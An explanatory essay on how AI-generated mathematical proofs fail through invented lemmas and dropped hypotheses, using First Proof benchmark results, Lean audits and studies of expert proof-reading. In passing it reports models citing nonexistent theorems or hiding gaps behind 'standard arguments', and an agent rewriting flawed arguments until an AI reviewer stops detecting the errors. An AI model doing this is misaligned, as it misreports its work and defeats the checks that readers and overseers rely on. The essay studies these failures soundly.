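In November, *A proof of the Manickam-Miklós-Singhi conjecture* (Fan and Chen, 2026) proved the conjecture in full, which settles the inequality in Problem 3 for all p up to 1/4. The comparison in the outline above is therefore true in that range, because a single coin gives exactly p and no choice of weights gives less. But a corrected proof would not need the comparison, since Fan and Chen's theorem gives the inequality directly. It would also leave the inequality unproved for p between 1/4 and 1/3. The Manickam–Miklós–Singhi bound fails when n/k is just above 3, so closing that gap needs at least a more restricted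 version of the bound.

A problem may be solved after a paper describes it as open. Milojević and Sudakov also described a related conjecture by Samuels as "widely open", and Ling (2026) has since proved it in *On Samuels' Conjecture*. Milojević and Sudakov had already explained why a proof of the conjecture would not immediately solve Problem 3.

Submission A made no such leap and did much better. It proved the inequality for p = 1/k and, by an apparently new argument, for p = 2/k with k ≥ 6. All three referees recommended minor revisions.

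### Steps that experts believe but nobody has proved

Problem 8 comes from tropical geometry, which studies shapes built from flat pieces as counterparts of ordinary algebraic shapes. In ordinary linear algebra, taking the orthogonal complement turns larger subspaces into smaller ones, and doing it twice gives back the original. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang asked whether a similar operation, defined only on some basic pieces of a tropical linear space, extends to all its tropical linear subspaces, and it does.

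The difficulty is that most lists of numbers do not describe a tropical linear space. In the smallest interesting case there are six numbers, p₁₂, p₁₃, p₁₄, p₂₃, p₂₄ and p₃₄, and the smallest of the sums

p₁₂ + p₃₄, p₁₃ + p₂₄, p₁₄ + p₂₃

has to occur at least twice. Sums of 0, 0 and 1 are fine, while 0, 1 and 2 are not. So after writing down a formula for the mirror operation, you still have to prove that its output always satisfies such conditions. Payne and Wang expected this to be the hard part. They gave a sufficiently advanced AI system a 60–70% chance of guessing the answer and constructing the map, but only 40–50% for a clear and correct verification.

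Submission A stated as a known fact that its equation (1) describes a flag of valuated matroids, which amounts to a nested sequence of tropical linear spaces. It cited two sources, but one proves a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees think the claim is probably true. They spent a lot of time on it and found some ideas for a proof, but agreed that it would take substantial work. They debated whether to ask for major revisions and settled on rejection.

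All the referees rejected Submission C. It was clear on the easy material but gave only one vague paragraph for the crucial step. That paragraph appealed to standard arguments that do not suffice and cited well-known works unrelated to the claim.

In Problem 10, an algebra of operators sits at each vertex of a graph, and algebras at neighbouring vertices commute. The task is to show that the large algebra built from them has a technical property called proper proximality. A similar theorem already exists for groups, but Srivatsav Kunnawalkam Elayavalli, who posed the problem, warned that arguments about groups do not always carry over to these algebras.

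Submission C had a coherent strategy but did not prove its central results, Lemmas 3.1 and 3.2. One referee wrote that it cited a paper for the main technical result but gave no hint of how to apply that paper. The same referee accepted that the approach works but called this "by no means obvious or routine". All three referees asked for major revisions.

### Truth and the cost of repair

| Proof | Invented lemma | Status | What a repair would take |
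|---|---|---|---|
| First batch, Question 1 | The Φ⁴ measure is equivalent to the free field in three dimensions | False | Impossible, because the conclusion is false |
| First batch, Question 2 | A suitable V exists by a "standard" result | False | A new proof of the key point |
| First batch, Question 8 | Edges and vertices have disjoint neighbourhoods | False | Long but feasible calculations |
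| Second batch, 3B | Comparison of arbitrary weights with equal ones | False | A different method |
| Second batch, 3C | Another version of the comparison | Open in June 2026, even in a weaker form | Proof of an open conjecture, or a different method |
| Second batch, 8A | Equation (1) describes a flag of valuated matroids | Probably true | Substantial work, with some ideas available |
| Second batch, 8C | The crucial step follows by standard arguments | Unproved; the referees' summary gives no view on its truth | A proof of the crucial step |
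| Second batch, 10C | Lemmas 3.1 and 3.2 | Probably true, since a referee says the approach works | Significant additional arguments |

Whether a lemma is true is a poor guide to how hard the proof is to repair. The false claim in Question 8 can be repaired, although Mohammed Abouzaid, who posed the question, says that the calculations would become extremely burdensome in any generalisation. The proof in 3C fails whether or not anyone refutes its comparison, because replacing the comparison means solving a problem at least as hard as the original.

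Even a lemma that is probably true can leave a lot of work to do. For submission A on Problem 10, whose approach was also correct, one referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to fix everything. The problem's author estimated that the original problem would take a strong graduate student two or three weeks. A reader who accepts such a proof as "correct apart from some details" could still have a fair share of the research left to do.

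### Two checks for a suspicious lemma

One check is to assume the lemma and see how much work remains. If a hard theorem follows in a few lines, the lemma contains most of the difficulty, and its proof should be the hardest part of the paper. Assuming the Φ⁴ equivalence leaves three short steps. Submission 4C left none, because the model cited a real paper for a theorem equivalent to the problem, and the paper does not contain that theorem.

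A powerful lemma can be correct. Most of the proof in submission 5A relies on a new estimate, but the submission also proves that estimate. The check only helps you decide where to spend your time. Knowing what experts can already do also helps. For Problem 3, the problem's authors could only reach p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, so a proof for every p up to 1/3 from two supposedly known lemmas should look suspicious.

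The other check is to try the lemma on extreme or very small cases. Suppose a proof for Problem 3 used the plausible claim that equal weights make X least likely to reach its average. (This is an illustration, not the lemma in submission B.) Take two coins with p = 0.3. With equal weights, X reaches its average if at least one coin lands heads, which has probability 0.51. With weights 0.8 and 0.2, only the first coin matters and the probability drops to 0.3, so the claim is false.

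The lemma from Question 2 fails in the smallest case, n = 1. In that case, V must be a constant multiple of a multiplicative function χ, so V is never zero, and the integrand usually varies. In the modulo 3 example from the previous section, its two terms are different complex numbers.

Question 4 of the first batch gives an even quicker example. For a polynomial r with roots λ₁, …, λₙ, it involves the quantity

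Φₙ(r) = Σᵢ (Σⱼ≠ᵢ 1/(λᵢ − λⱼ))².

Nikhil Srivastava, who posed the question, reports that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro wrongly asserted that Φₙ(r) can be computed from the residues of (r′/r)′ at the roots of r. The residue at a root λ is the coefficient of 1/(x − λ) in the expansion around λ. These residues are 0 for every polynomial, so they contain no information about Φₙ. For example, if r = x(x − 1), then (r′/r)′ = −1/x² − 1/(x − 1)², which has residue 0 at both roots, while Φ₂(r) = 2.

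Passing such tests is only weak evidence that a lemma is true, so it still needs a proof. Specialists who had spent a lot of time on the claim in submission 8A still thought it looked right, but they could not find a proof in the literature and did not have a complete one of their own.

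## Why do these errors survive a casual reading?

### A missing condition leaves no false sentence

Here is a short proof that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n. "Let n² = 3x, where x is a whole number. Then n·n = 3x, so 3 divides n." The result is true, but the same argument with 4 in place of 3 would prove that if n² is divisible by 4, then so is n, which is false for n = 2. The proof never mentions that 3 is prime, which is the condition it needs. A prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors, and 4 doesn't have that property.

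In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock tracked the eyes of 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates as they judged whether each of six proofs, including a version of this one, was valid. Five of the mathematicians accepted this proof and seven rejected it. Three of the other proofs contained clear mistakes, and all 12 mathematicians rejected all three. Eight of the 18 students accepted one of those three, which relied on the false statement that every number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. (The number 9 is a counterexample, since its only prime factor is 3.)

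The experts agreed about plain mistakes but disagreed about the proof with a missing reason. The sample is small, though. They also split seven to five on a proof that earlier researchers had chosen as clearly valid, so some of the disagreement may have been about style.

The split was widest, at six against six, on a proof that the integral of 1/x is ln x. Written with limits of integration, it starts from the formula

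∫₁ˣ tᵏ dt = (x^(k+1) − 1)/(k + 1), for k ≠ −1.

As k tends to −1, the right-hand side tends to ln x and tᵏ tends to 1/t. Concluding from this that the integral of 1/t from 1 to x is ln x requires exchanging a limit with an integral, which the proof does without justification. One line is enough to justify it here. If x > 1 and k < 0, then tᵏ is at most 1 on [1, x], so dominated convergence applies with g = 1.

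Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, then gave this argument to 109 research mathematicians, describing it as a submission to a journal of expository mathematics. A later review by Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, reports that 29 called it valid and 80 invalid. Half of the applied mathematicians accepted it, compared with 17% of the pure mathematicians.

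The researchers then told everyone that another mathematician had objected to the exchange of limit and integral. Over 80% thought the objection reasonable. But of the 29 who had accepted the proof, 24 said that the objection didn't make it invalid, and so did about a quarter of those who had rejected it. An omission can therefore survive after somebody points it out, because readers disagree about whether it matters. The experiment doesn't show how many of the 29 had noticed the exchange before they accepted the proof.

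Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians largely agreed on typical proofs that used standard methods, but disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one.

Authors can miss their own omissions too. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* describes its author's sixty-page argument that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. Formalising the last step required stating a separate claim that the manuscript had passed over, and until that claim was written down, there was no sentence to question.

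### Looking for what isn't there takes effort

To check an unexplained step, a reader must decide whether it needs a reason, work out which reason the author had in mind, and test that reason. The eye-tracking data from Inglis and Alcock's experiment fit this description. The mathematicians' eyes jumped between lines about 79 times per proof, compared with about 53 for the students, and most of the extra jumps were between neighbouring lines.

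On the proof with the false statement about remainders, the researchers also counted how often readers went back to the previous line and then returned. Mathematicians did this 14.9 more times at the steps that needed a reason than at the steps that didn't, while students did it only 5.0 more times. The gap between the two groups was barely statistically significant, and eye movements can't show what anyone was thinking. Still, experts seem to find missing reasons partly by searching harder for them, which casual readers don't do.

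Students who reject a flawed proof often haven't found the flaw. Weber (2008) describes an earlier study in which 13 undergraduates read a flawed proof in real analysis. Six rejected it, but only two of them had a legitimate mathematical reason.

Experts take shortcuts as well. In Weber's own study, eight mathematicians read six to eight short arguments each and were unsure of a claim 77 times in total. Weber and colleagues report that the mathematicians wrote out a proof of the doubtful claim only 15 times. They settled for an informal argument 33 times and for examples 19 times, sometimes a single example. In a separate survey of 54 mathematicians with refereeing experience, 43% said it was not uncommon for them to check a doubtful statement on one or more carefully chosen examples and then read on.

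Trying a few examples is a sensible way to catch a wild claim, but it often misses a dropped hypothesis because the first examples that come to mind usually satisfy the missing condition. Most people would test the false claim about Σaₙbₙ from the first section with something like aₙ = 1/n² and bₙ = 1 + 1/n, for which the claim holds. They are much less likely to think of the zigzagging counterexample.

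Researchers disagree about whether experts skim a proof before reading it closely. Weber and Mejía-Ramos (2013) reanalysed Inglis and Alcock's eye-tracking data and found frequent initial skimming, where the original analysis had found none. *Watching mathematicians read mathematics* (Inglis and Alcock, 2018), a later eye-tracking study of mathematicians reading whole research papers, again found no evidence of initial skimming. Whether or not they skimmed, the readers in the first experiment had been asked to judge validity, which is more than a casual reader sets out to do.

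### "Standard" asks for trust

Mathematicians can't check everything they use. A complete proof of the classification of finite simple groups would run to more than 10,000 pages, and most mathematicians accept the result without having read it all. In a survey of 118 research mathematicians that Weber and colleagues report, 72% said it was not uncommon for them to believe that a proof is correct because it is in an academic journal. One mathematician in an interview study said, "If it's in a journal, then I assume it is." In the survey, 83% said they were often very confident in a proof because it was in a respected journal and by an author they trusted.

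Words like "standard" and "well known" encourage readers to extend this trust to a claim that may never have been published or refereed. Correct proofs use these words too. Submission A on Problem 9 of First Proof's second batch called some results from recent papers "standard". The results were real and the right papers were in the bibliography, but the text didn't cite them, which made the solution harder to check. In Submission C on Problem 8, the phrase "standard arguments" replaced the crucial step. A reader who knows neither field can't tell from the wording which submission is missing a step.

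Vaguer appeals can have a similar effect. The calculus proof above justifies one of its limits "by properties of e". A mathematician in Inglis and Alcock's experiment thought the proof was probably valid but saw "a lot of assumptions sort of hidden under the hood there". One of those assumptions is that (1 + y/n)ⁿ tends to eʸ. That is true for a fixed y, but in this proof y changes with n. The step can be repaired, but the written proof gives no sign that it needs to be.

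Weber and colleagues describe an experiment in which 190 mathematicians rated how persuasive an argument was on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who knew that it came from a textbook by J. E. Littlewood, a famous analyst, rated it over 17 points higher than those who saw it without a name. But the argument wasn't a proof, and the effect disappeared for actual proofs, perhaps because they were so simple. The surveys only record what mathematicians say about themselves. When asked about refereeing, 39% said a trusted author often made them very confident in a manuscript's proof, and 41% disagreed. None of these studies tested the word "standard", so its effect on readers is a plausible guess.

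### Detail in the wrong places

The referees in Abouzaid and colleagues complained of proofs that treated routine parts "in meticulous detail" but glossed over the hardest steps. This pattern is particularly bad for a reader who samples the text. Suppose a 12-page proof, the longest that First Proof allowed, spends half a page on its hard step and the rest on routine work. Someone who checks three of the 24 half-pages at random will miss the hard step seven times out of eight. Because those three half-pages are correct and neatly set out, the reader becomes more confident in the proof.

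Submission 8C followed this pattern, and the referees found its writing generally clear. So did 6D, in which they found no mathematical errors before the closing claim. Submission D on Problem 1 is a stranger case because it tried to prove a false statement and spent most of its length verifying a hypothesis that it had added and didn't need.

Pedantry makes it harder to concentrate on a proof. Submission 1B was correct, but it proved statements that no mathematician would have bothered to prove, and it was sometimes so pedantic that the referees lost the train of thought. Submission 9B includes an explanation that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. One referee of 6B, another correct solution, warned that its technical arguments were so interleaved and unmotivated that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line". A tired reader probably misses more errors, but the referees' complaints don't measure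 that.

A proof can be correct even if its level of detail is uneven. All four systems solved Problem 7 correctly, and all four explained standard facts in more detail than necessary while leaving out some of the less standard arguments. Still, if a proof suddenly becomes brief where the problem is hard, that is the first place to check.

### Polish is cheap for a model

Polishing a proof takes a person effort, and someone who has fixed the notation, numbered the lemmas and explained the easy steps has probably spent time on the hard steps too. A neat manuscript is therefore some evidence of a careful human author, but a model produces neat prose whether or not the argument works. Similarly, when a specialist skips a step as routine, you can usually infer that the specialist has seen it done and would be embarrassed if it failed, but you can't infer this when a model skips a step.

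Harnesses may make these errors harder to notice. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents must satisfy AI reviewers before they can finish. When an agent can't fix a flawed argument, this requirement sometimes leads it to produce a version whose errors the reviewer no longer detects. People can find such arguments hard to untangle too. Repeated revision removes the errors the reviewer can detect, so the ones that remain are harder to spot.

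Polishing can also introduce errors. *Danus* (2026) describes a system that stores individually checked facts and then writes a paper from them. In its experiments, errors were much more common in the rewritten text than in the stored facts. The results and overall argument were typically correct, but the written reasoning went wrong where several facts had been compressed into one. The system therefore has to check the finished manuscript as well.

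The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from economics. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) gave one model the same problem in three ways: a single pass, a contest with a second model that tried to refute it, and a multi-agent project with a reviewer. The single pass looked the most finished but had no numerical check or second opinion. The multi-agent output looked the least finished because it was full of flags marking unproved steps. The comparison covers one problem run by one person, and Koren hasn't verified the mathematics. It shows that the neatest output had received the least checking, but it doesn't show that this output contained the most errors.

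Nobody seems to have measured whether polished writing is a weaker sign of correctness in AI proofs than in human ones. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, asserts that issues in AI-assisted papers are harder to spot on the surface, but it doesn't test this. In First Proof, 8C was lucid but failed, while all three referees found 6C correct and complete, though one called it "not well written". To settle the question, referees would have to score exposition and correctness separately for human and AI proofs of the same problems, without knowing which were which.

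### What careful referees catch

Experts with enough time do find these faults. For the second batch, Abouzaid and colleagues recruited 30 specialists, assigned two or three to each solution, brought them together for two days and told them to give correctness the greatest weight. All three referees of submission 4C spotted the nonexistent theorem. The specialists also caught the misquoted theorem in 5C, which the editors thought would be subtle for a non-expert. The referees knew they were reading AI output, so they had reason to be suspicious. An error that every referee missed wouldn't appear in the reports.

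It would also be unfair to hold models to a standard that people don't meet. *SnapJudge* (2026), which is mainly about detecting AI-written scientific text, includes a test in which a model scored flaws in machine-learning proofs from 0 to 10. Thirteen proofs that reviewers had described as correct still averaged 4.2, and the scoring guide describes a 3 or 4 as "a real gap that a careful reader repairs in one line". The instructions told the model that every proof has a problem, which may have raised the scores. But they also fairly described published proofs as compressing steps and leaving hypotheses implicit in ways a referee wouldn't object to.

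Few proofs will get the attention that First Proof's did. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) warns that AI proofs could accumulate faster than anyone can verify them and overwhelm a volunteer-based review system. Even important results can be released with mistakes. Liu reports that an AI checker found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints that OpenAI had released on major problems. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, which outside experts confirmed. The main conclusions survived revision.

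## How common are these errors in current models?

No study seems to have measured how often the models of late 2026 invent lemmas or drop hypotheses. The best evidence comes from First Proof's June round, where at least 9 of the 39 submissions failed because of one of these two faults, including all five that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro got wrong when it worked alone. In October, OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra got only three of ten problems wrong for any reason. Other datasets contain far more proofs, but their problems are easier and their labels are less reliable.

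### School and undergraduate problems in 2025

Guo and colleagues tested ten models on RFMDataset, a set of 200 proof problems (52 junior high school, 88 senior high school and 60 undergraduate). Each model had one attempt per problem. A May 2025 preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged every proof and labelled the errors.

The scores are now out of date. The best model, a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, proved 59.5% of the statements. OpenAI's o3 proved 32.5%, and four of the ten models proved 15% or less. Together the models produced about 1,400 failed proofs. Four labels dominated: logical violation, vague argument, incomplete proof and hidden assumption. The last is the closest to a dropped hypothesis. The mix was similar across models and difficulty levels, so these faults weren't specific to one company's training.

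The hidden-assumption label also covers theorems whose hypotheses hold but go unchecked, so it isn't a count of dropped hypotheses. In discussing their results, Guo and colleagues describe the error as using conditions that the problem doesn't provide, which is closer to adding an assumption.

Human graders checked 240 of the proofs and mostly agreed with the AI judge. Where they disagreed, the judge tended to be too strict. For example, it could mark a proof as incomplete for using an unfamiliar theorem, even if the proof used it correctly. But the human graders only decided whether each proof passed or failed, so this check doesn't show whether the error labels were right. The judge was also one of the ten models tested, and it came second.

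### What Lean flagged in 2026

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues give a much larger count from newer models. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to prove theorems from public collections, mostly in algebra, inequalities and number theory, and used Claude Opus 4.8 for an earlier subset. The model wrote each step twice, once in prose and once in Lean, without seeing whether Lean accepted it. Lean then located the first step that failed, and a second model call classified the failure.

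Step 5 of one of these proofs is the claim that conjugation by y fixes x, i.e. yxy⁻¹ = x. This is true only if x and y commute, and the proof includes no argument that they do. Every later step depends on this small invented lemma.

Before the final filtering, about 6,600 of the dataset's 13,007 proofs had failed. The first error was an unjustified assumption in 21.3% of the failures and a theorem misapplication in 9.2%. In the blind audit mentioned in the first section, Claude Opus 5 judged 26 of 30 "theorem misapplications" and 13 of 30 "unjustified assumptions" to be sound.

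A sound step can fail in Lean if its formal version means something slightly different. For example, a − b + b = a is true for all integers. But subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0 and the lemma for natural numbers needs the condition b ≤ a. If a model writes the correct identity in prose but uses the natural-number lemma without that condition, Lean rejects the step.

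If the audited steps are typical, only 17 in 30 of the reported unjustified assumptions are real, which reduces their share of the failed proofs from 21.3% to about 12%. For theorem misapplication, 4 in 30 are real, and the share falls from 9.2% to about 1.2%. These estimates are rough because the audit covered only 30 steps per class. Plausible ranges are 8% to 16% for unjustified assumptions and 0.5% to 3% for theorem misapplication.

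The count of failed proofs is also too high, since the same judge found no error in 20 of 47 proofs labelled incorrect in a separate audit. As a share of the proofs that really are flawed, unjustified assumptions return to roughly 21%, because Lean overcounted them about as much as it overcounted errors in general. Theorem misapplication rises only to about 2%. As a share of all 13,007 proofs, the corrected figures are about 6% for unjustified assumptions and 0.6% for theorem misapplication.

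Judging by these numbers, Claude invented small lemmas fairly often on hard competition-style problems and seldom misapplied a named theorem. The numbers may understate dropped hypotheses, because some were probably classed as "missing cases or side conditions". They also include only the first failure in each proof. The prover and the judge were both Claude models, so they might miss the same errors.

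### First Proof in June 2026

First Proof tests models on new research mathematics, with human experts as graders. For the second batch, Abouzaid and colleagues collected ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. The contributors first tried their problems on several public models with a 30-minute limit, and those models solved none of the ten that entered the benchmark. This screening makes the test harder than a random sample of research lemmas, so error rates on everyday research questions may be lower.

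Four systems then had 24 hours to answer all ten problems without human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own. Two academic harnesses, ProofCouncil and UCLA's Moonshot, relied mainly on the same model, while Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro. The referees didn't know which system had written which solution. They rated ProofCouncil's solutions "essentially flawless" or "minor revisions" on six problems, Moonshot's and ChatGPT's on five each, and Momus's on one.

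Technical problems affected two of these scores. ProofCouncil submitted nothing for Problem 6 because OpenAI's servers repeatedly returned errors, so its score is six passes in nine attempts. The editors thought it would plausibly have passed Problem 6 too, since ChatGPT did and ProofCouncil had done at least as well as ChatGPT on every other problem. The Momus team reported that timeouts or a similar fault had corrupted at least four calls, so Momus's nine failures are weak evidence about Gemini.

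There were 17 passes and 22 failures altogether. Abouzaid and colleagues don't sort the failures by type, but the editors' summaries are detailed enough for a rough count. The numbers in brackets are problem numbers.

| Main fault | ProofCouncil | Moonshot | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented lemma | 1 (8) | 1 (3) | 4 (3, 4, 8, 10) | 1 (6) | 7 |
| Dropped hypothesis | 0 | 0 | 1 (5) | 1 (2) | 2 |
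| Unclear gap or false claim | 1 (10) | 1 (8) | 0 | 2 (4, 10) | 4 |
| Openly partial solution | 1 (4) | 1 (5) | 0 | 2 (5, 9) | 4 |
| Wrong answer or different problem | 0 | 2 (4, 10) | 0 | 3 (1, 3, 8) | 5 |
| All failures | 3 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 22 |

The first two rows contain 9 of the 39 submissions, or 23%. Including the unclear row raises this to 13, or a third. That row contains two proofs with unjustified or incomprehensible steps, one that opens with two false inequalities, and one that uses a made-up definition. Other readers might sort some cases differently. For example, Momus misapplied Schwartz's theorem on Problem 2 but also labeled its solution as only partial.

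All of ChatGPT's failures are in the first two rows. OpenAI supplied the prompt, which required a proof or a careful citation for every intermediate statement. The prompt also included the instruction "do not return until a complete proof is achieved", which might have made the model less likely to admit a gap. The count of five in ten was obtained under that instruction, and the model might have done better if it had been allowed to stop.

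Of the eight failures by ProofCouncil and Moonshot, only two clearly involved an invented lemma or a dropped hypothesis. Two others were openly partial. Moonshot's output for Problem 5 listed conditions that would imply the result and labeled all of them unproven. The proof is as incomplete as one with a dropped hypothesis, but the reader can see what is missing.

The table counts only how often these errors broke a proof. It leaves out smaller faults in proofs that passed, such as ChatGPT's misquotation of Sadowsky on Problem 2, so the errors must occur somewhat more often than the table shows.

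### First Proof in October 2026

First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) covers five systems and ten new problems, with human proofs of up to 12 pages. About 30 referees scored the systems' solutions separately for correctness, exposition and attribution. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5. A system scored zero on any problem for which it submitted nothing.

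| System | Main models | Submitted | Correct | Not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, GPT-6 Astra and others | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Penalizing wrong proofs gives a system a reason to decline problems. Suppose a correct proof earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and declining earns 0. If the system estimates that its proof is correct with probability q, submitting it earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average, which is better than declining only if q is more than one half. Siege, a proof-writing harness from Anthropic, declined five problems and solved three of the other five. MerLean solved one more problem but submitted six failed proofs, compared with Siege's two. Siege's record may be better for someone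 who has to read the output.

Nearly half of the failed submissions came from Humanize, whose base model is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it. First Proof reports that all ten of Humanize's solutions contained major errors. Reviewers found the system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. The figures for the best closed systems therefore don't apply to proofs from downloaded models.

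The published totals don't separate invented lemmas and dropped hypotheses from other errors, but they set an upper limit. These faults broke at most three of GPT-6 Astra's ten proofs, whereas they broke five of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten in June. For ProofCouncil, the limit is one in ten. In June it had one clear case and one unclear case in nine attempts, so its totals can't show whether these faults became rarer.

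According to the announcement, ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each got two more correct answers than in June. That implies a June score of seven for ProofCouncil, one more than the six solutions that passed. The missing Problem 6 may explain the difference, and Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, also put the best June score at "six or seven". So ProofCouncil improved by two or three problems.

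The two rounds used different problems and scoring rules, and both systems had newer models available. Ten problems is also a small sample. If you treat them as a random draw, seven correct answers are compatible with a true success rate from about 35% to 93%. The improvement is probably real, since these models have improved at so much else, but First Proof can't measure its size precisely.

Citations also improved, but they were still inadequate in many solutions. In June, according to Abouzaid and colleagues, referees flagged missing or incorrect citations in at least eight of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten solutions and six of ProofCouncil's nine. In October, First Proof reports, referees found the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's ten. At least three of GPT-6 Astra's seven correct solutions therefore had inadequate citations. The attribution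 score covers missing credit as well as false references, so a low score does not reliably indicate that a proof contains an invented lemma.

### The 722 manuscripts from OpenAI

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an internal model on 372 open problems. It withdrew three for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Liu attributes the withdrawals to a sign error, which is neither an invented lemma nor a dropped hypothesis. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 14 more that needed repairs and point out that this is normal in frontier mathematics. It is unclear how many of those 14 contained either fault.

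Of the 722 manuscripts, 17 (2.4%) had a known fault within the first few days. This is a lower limit on the share with errors, because about half were unverified at release, by Liu's estimate, and few people could have read many of them by then. The eleven preprints in which an AI checker found mistakes, mentioned in the previous section, came from the same release. They concerned major problems and may not be typical, but closer checking probably explains much of the gap between 2.4% and eleven out of eleven. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes a public repository with a protocol for revising papers, so the count of known faults can keep rising.

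The manuscripts are also a selection of the model's best work. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems and released results on 372 of them, or 9%. Leech and colleagues note that only ten of the proofs come with their prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. So nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many faulty proofs the model wrote for the other 3,600 or so problems, or how many it detected on its own.

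Another 42% of the results come with a complete proof in Lean, which rejects any proof that relies on an invented lemma, so the risk to readers is mostly in the results without one. Any error rate for this release measures the model together with OpenAI's checking. Someone who gives one of the same problems to a chatbot gets the model's answer without that checking.

### Why there is no single rate

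In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe announced AI solutions as "a numerator without a denominator", because companies rarely disclose the problems their models failed to solve. Their benchmark consists of 68 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem and answers written in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%), and four other systems solved none.

The same model solved 70% of the problems in First Proof. A prose version of the Erdős test might produce up to 66 faulty proofs out of 68, or almost none if the model reported its failures. An error rate is hard to interpret without the difficulty of the problems and the number of times the model gave no answer.

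A model's error rate also depends on its harness, the software around it. ProofCouncil and MerLean both used GPT-6 Astra, but one solved nine problems and the other four, which is fewer than the model solved alone. GPT-6 Astra therefore has at least three different error rates on First Proof.

The measured frequency of these errors depends on the denominator. In the data from Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, unjustified assumptions make up 21.3% of the failed proofs before the final filtering. Removing the failures that were mostly problems with Lean raises this share to about a third, although the category contains exactly the same proofs. As a share of all the proofs, and corrected for the audit, the figure is about 6%.

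### Fewer broken proofs, but perhaps a different mix

Models are making fewer errors on problems of a given difficulty. The cleanest comparison, though old, is from RFMDataset, where the same judge graded two versions of DeepSeek's R1 on the same 200 problems. The January 2025 version proved 14% of the statements, and the May version proved 37%. Because the mix of errors was similar in weak and strong models, hidden assumptions probably became rarer about as fast as other errors. The First Proof results suggest the same trend for much harder problems.

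The mix of errors may have changed since then. Logical violations, which include algebra mistakes, were among the four dominant labels in 2025. In First Proof's June round, only one of the 22 failures looks like a miscalculation. On Problem 4, Momus stated two inequalities that fail a simple scaling check, because enlarging both shapes by a factor c multiplies one side by c⁴ and the other by c⁵. Invented lemmas were the largest group. Models may have learned to calculate reliably but still can't always supply the hard idea. But the June problems were also much harder, and human experts graded the proofs, so the difference may come from the tests.

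The number of faulty proofs can also grow while the error rate falls, because models now write so many proofs. If 5% of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts contained a proof-breaking error, about 36 would be faulty, compared with the 22 failed solutions that First Proof's referees dealt with in June.

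## Which areas of mathematics are worst affected?

There is little evidence that analysis, the study of limits, integrals and other infinite processes, is the area worst affected by these errors. Many people expect it to be, and there is a good argument for this view, at least for dropped hypotheses. In First Proof's June round, an invented lemma or a dropped hypothesis broke 4 of 12 proofs in analysis and probability and 5 of 27 in other fields, but the difference could easily be chance. No study from 2026 seems to count the two faults by field on a larger scale.

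### Where theorems carry many conditions

A finite table of numbers always has the same total whether you add it row by row or column by column, but an infinite table can have different totals. Suppose every diagonal cell contains 1, the cell to the right of each 1 contains −1, and every other cell contains 0. Every row adds up to 0, so the rows total 0. But the first column adds up to 1 and every other column to 0, so the columns total 1. Changing the order is safe under an extra condition, for example that no entry is negative. Analysis is full of such changes of order, and each theorem that permits one needs conditions that exclude examples like this. The same conditions apply in probability because an expected value is a sum or an integral.

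Infinite-dimensional spaces bring further conditions. In ordinary n-dimensional space, every non-empty closed set has a point nearest to any given point. An exam question in a Lean test of analysis by Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-ProofBench*, extends this to infinite dimensions. There the set must also be convex and the space reflexive, a technical condition that every finite-dimensional space meets. For a space that isn't reflexive, take sequences with length |x₁| + |x₂| + …, and consider the set where

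x₂/2 + 2x₃/3 + 3x₄/4 + … = 1.

This set is closed and convex and contains points of length 2, 3/2, 4/3 and so on, but no point of length 1 or less. So it has no point nearest to zero. The exam question itself omits the hypothesis that the set is non-empty, which the Lean version had to add.

Basic algebra often needs fewer checks because the definitions include the conditions. A theorem about all finite groups applies to any group you know is finite. In more advanced algebra, theorems more often need further conditions. Let R be the fractions whose denominators are not divisible by a prime p, and let M be a module over R, a collection of elements that you can add together and multiply by members of R. Nakayama's lemma implies that if pM = M then M = 0, provided that finitely many elements generate M. Without that condition, the rational numbers are a counterexample, since every rational number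 is p times some rational number. Theorems in topology also have conditions, such as the compactness that models dropped on Question 7 of First Proof's first batch.

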